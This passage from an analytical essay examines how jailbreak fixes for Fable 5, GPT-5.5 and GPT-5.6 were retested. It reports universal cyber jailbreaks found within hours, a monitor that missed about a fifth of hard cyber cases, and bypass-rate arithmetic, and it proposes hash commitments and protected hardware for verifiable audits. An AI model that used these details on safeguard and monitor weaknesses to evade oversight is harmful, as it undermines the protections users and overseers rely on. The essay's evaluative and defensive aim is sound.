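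The government can still respond if the fix fails. In a letter quoted by the reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider imposing a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to maintain the fix, but deployers might not learn that it had failed until they lost access to the model again.

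Amazon added a newer model, Fable 5.2, to Bedrock on November 9, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). CAISI's verdict on the June safeguards can't show whether the old technique works on that model. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that cloud customers "still need ways to test whether those controls work as intended". She was referring to controls on AI agents, but the same is true of safety fixes.

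### GPT-5.5 and the check that failed

In the GPT-5.5 case, from April 2026, the public learned more about the jailbreak than about the repair. The UK's AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including tasks that ran over many turns. OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, and The Decoder gives the same account.

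OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute tried to check the final configuration but couldn't, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI does not explain what the problem was, or whether there was time to correct it and repeat the test before launch.

This uncomfortable admission is useful because deployers could learn from it that the original flaw was serious, that skilled people had needed less than a working day to exploit it, and that the institute had not confirmed the repair. A cautious company could have added its own filters or waited. In June, Anthropic's customers could read a much higher number, but they had no comparable statement of what remained unchecked.

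Other outside testers examined the final version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that the safeguards blocked all "verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks" from separate red-teaming campaigns, but it doesn't explain how jailbreaks were judged to be verified and high-severity. The blocked attacks were also ones OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI doesn't say whether they included the institute's jailbreak, the one that most needed a retest.

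The institute used requests supplied by OpenAI, which somewhat limits its independence. A jailbreak that works on every request on the developer's own list is still strong evidence of a flaw, because the developer can't object that the tester chose unfair requests. Blocking every request on that list would be weaker evidence of a successful fix, since the developer could have tuned its safeguards to those requests.

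### GPT-5.6

The institute had even more access to GPT-5.6. Its testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the classifiers' labels in real time. Over several rounds, they reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. According to OpenAI's system card, the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round so far, often within hours. These jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not seem to make the model less capable.

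An ordinary attacker can't see a monitor's reasoning, so "within hours" probably exaggerates how quickly one could succeed. But each new jailbreak got past a system that OpenAI had already improved in response to earlier findings, so the earlier fixes had not blocked the whole approach.

OpenAI writes that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that the institute reported. It does not report an outside retest of those last changes, so the evidence that they work comes only from OpenAI. The institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. A deployer can conclude that the known attacks probably work less well than before, and that a skilled attacker would find others.

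Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on June 3. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but does not say whether the testers confirmed this. OpenAI values its long relationships with these testers because people who already know the system work faster. But a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason not to embarrass its client. An unnamed firm also risks less damage to its reputation if it misses something.

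### The fall from 10% to zero

The GPT-5.6 system card also reports tests that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

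This is a proper comparison of the same attack before and after a fix, which neither Anthropic nor CAISI has published for Fable 5. But OpenAI itself found the attack, built the protections and ran both tests. The institute's jailbreaks are separate, and OpenAI gives no before-and-after figures for them.

The zero also refers to whole tasks, each of which can take hundreds of exchanges between the model and its tools, and the attack has to get past the safeguards throughout. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the attack fails as soon as the safeguards block one. To finish about 10% of tasks, the attack has to get through on about 98% of steps. If a fix lowers the rate per step to 95%, the attack finishes only about 0.6% of tasks (0.95¹⁰⁰), and a small test could easily show no successes.

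So a fall from 10% to zero does not mean that the safeguards now block most individual requests. That may be good enough for cyberattacks, where OpenAI argues that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak at every turn will soon find it too much work. It would be much less reassuring if a single answer were enough to cause harm.

OpenAI also published figures for the system that monitors conversations. On a test set that OpenAI built to be difficult, the system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases and 94.8% of high-risk biological ones. Publishing these figures doesn't expose any prompts. A deployer can see from them that about a fifth of the hard cyber cases got past this layer, which the phrase "extraordinarily strong" doesn't convey.

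### What a deployer can conclude

| Test | Version tested | What became public | Tester's interests | What a deployer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on Fable 5 | Old and new safeguards | General praise, reported by Anthropic | Part of the department that lifted the controls | A capable outsider looked at the fix and raised no public objection |
| Amazon on Fable 5 | New safeguards, which it helped improve | A general endorsement | Investor in Anthropic and seller of the model | The finder of the flaw is satisfied |
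| UK institute on GPT-5.5 | Old safeguards; the check of the final ones failed | Time needed, breadth of the jailbreak, the failed check | Government body, using OpenAI's requests | The flaw was serious and the fix unconfirmed |
| Red-team campaigns on GPT-5.5 | Final version | All verified severe jailbreaks blocked | Worked on OpenAI's campaigns | The fix stops those known attacks |
| UK institute on GPT-5.6 | Successive versions | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Government body with privileged access | Similar attacks probably remain |
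| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 | Before and after added protections | 10.0% and 0% for one attack | Developer | One known attack no longer completes the tested tasks |

Only the two government bodies had no product to sell, but they depend on developers for access, at least where testing is voluntary. A developer that disliked the UK institute's findings could give it less access next time. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results that make its own model look weak.

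Even a very good tester could have had the same failed check on GPT-5.5, because the developer decides which version the tester sees. Even the special connection that OpenAI gave its private testers for GPT-5.6 only "mirrors product behavior". A tester could guard against a mismatch by keeping a few ordinary customer accounts and running a small sample of the tests through them on launch day. Noticeably different results would show that the tester had examined the wrong system. The tester would need OpenAI's permission to do this, because it would be sending prohibited requests.

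None of the retests in the table gives a deployer an independent bypass rate for the model version it uses. The tester could supply that rate without releasing any prompts, along with the exact version tested and the underlying counts, which Anthropic did not give for its 99% figure. The tester should also state whether the developer had to approve the wording. A shared severity scale, such as the one described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, would make the findings easier to compare but wouldn't replace the bypass rate and counts.

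### Publishing a fingerprint of the tests

Even with those numbers, deployers would have to trust that the tester hadn't dropped awkward test cases after seeing the results. Cryptography can remove this doubt. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint.

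Suppose that an independent tester has written 300 variants of the trick that makes the reading club's assistant give away endings. It could proceed as follows:

1. Put the conversations, the judging rule and the planned number of runs into one file, and add a long random string.
2. Publish the file's fingerprint before testing the fix.
3. Test the old and new assistants and publish both bypass rates.
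4. Release the file when the prompts are no longer dangerous, so that anyone can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

The random string protects files whose contents are easy to guess. If the novel had 20 characters and the file held only the murderer's name, a reader could compute the fingerprint of each character's name and see which one matched. A long random string makes this impractical, because the reader would have to guess the string too.

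A match proves that the tester had settled on exactly these tests by the date of the fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the tests were good, that the tester ran them or that the developer hadn't seen them. A dishonest tester could also publish fingerprints of ten test sets and later reveal only the one with the most flattering results. A public register listing every fingerprint and the fix it belonged to would make this obvious.

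The fingerprint proves almost nothing until somebody opens the file. This is a serious limitation for test cases about biological weapons, because the prompts may never be safe to release. The tester could instead show an auditor the whole file, or only a sample. To allow sampling, the tester would compute a fingerprint for each test case, including a separate random string in each, and then combine the fingerprints in pairs until only one remained, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The tester publishes the final fingerprint and can later prove that any one case belonged to the original set without revealing the others.

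The auditor would see a random sample of the cases, drawn after publication. If 10% of the cases were padding, such as prompts that the old assistant had already refused, a sample of 30 would include at least one of these about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). The auditor would need the old assistant, or reliable records of its replies, to recognise the padding.

Bricman (2023) proposed a related method in *Hashmarks* that hides the correct answers instead, publishing the questions openly and the answers only as fingerprints. Someone testing a model computes the fingerprint of each of the model's answers and looks for a match, so nobody has to publish the dangerous knowledge. This suits questions with one short, exact answer but works badly for conversation, because "the butler" and "it was the butler" have unrelated fingerprints. Short answers are also easier to guess, a risk Bricman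 considers.

The method doesn't help when the prompt itself is dangerous, as it usually is with a jailbreak. A tester could still use it to publish part of a weapons test's judging rule as fingerprints, with less risk of revealing the answers.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions a fingerprint in its account of these fixes, and no developer seems to have published one for a safety fix. Anthropic could have published one alongside its 99% figure in June with almost no effort. It considers the outputs harmless, so it could also have promised to publish the test file after a year. Customers would still have had to trust the figure until then, but Anthropic would have known that someone could eventually check which tests it was based on.

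### Running secret tests in protected hardware

A fingerprint doesn't stop the developer from reading the prompts when the tester sends them to its servers. Protected hardware can. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the owner of the computer can't read. A retest in such an area would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a test program and inspect its code.
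2. The processor loads the program, computes its fingerprint and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Both sides check the signature, which shows that the agreed program is running inside genuine protected hardware.
4. The developer sends in the model, and the tester sends in the prompts. Each encrypts its own material so that only the sealed program can open it.
5. The program runs the prompts, judges the replies and releases only the agreed totals.

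If the hardware is sound, the developer never sees the prompts and the tester never sees the model's weights. Both can be confident that the totals come from the agreed program. The tester could then reuse its held-out variants after the next fix, which it can't safely do if the developer can read them.

Running the test inside the sealed area doesn't correct a flawed judging program or a weak set of prompts. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and install its security updates, because researchers have found ways to extract secrets from protected hardware before.

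The most difficult problem is confirming that the model in the sealed area is the one customers use. The developer could submit a better-behaved version, or it could forget a setting, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.5. To address this, the program could publish a fingerprint of everything the developer supplied, including classifiers and settings. If the commercial service ran on similar hardware and produced the same fingerprint, deployers could see that the two matched. A mistake like the one with GPT-5.5 would show up as a mismatch if the fingerprint covered the faulty setting.

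That would be a large change for a hosted service, because the developer may adjust some of its safeguards every week, and each adjustment would change the fingerprint. A developer would probably start with the model and its main classifiers, which would have covered the part of Fable 5 that Anthropic repaired in June.

Google's trial with MLCommons uses this kind of hardware, but it measures general performance on a benchmark, not whether a particular fix worked. No developer appears to have used the technique to check a safety fix.

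The technique also suits rerunning known jailbreaks much better than finding new ones. A sealed program can rerun a known jailbreak and 300 held-out variants without any help, but an expert looking for a new jailbreak needs to read each reply before deciding what to try next. The UK institute's testers had live feedback from the classifiers while they developed their attacks on GPT-5.6, which a program that returned only a total would not have given them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI needed to correct the configuration and let the institute run its test again, which required no new technology.
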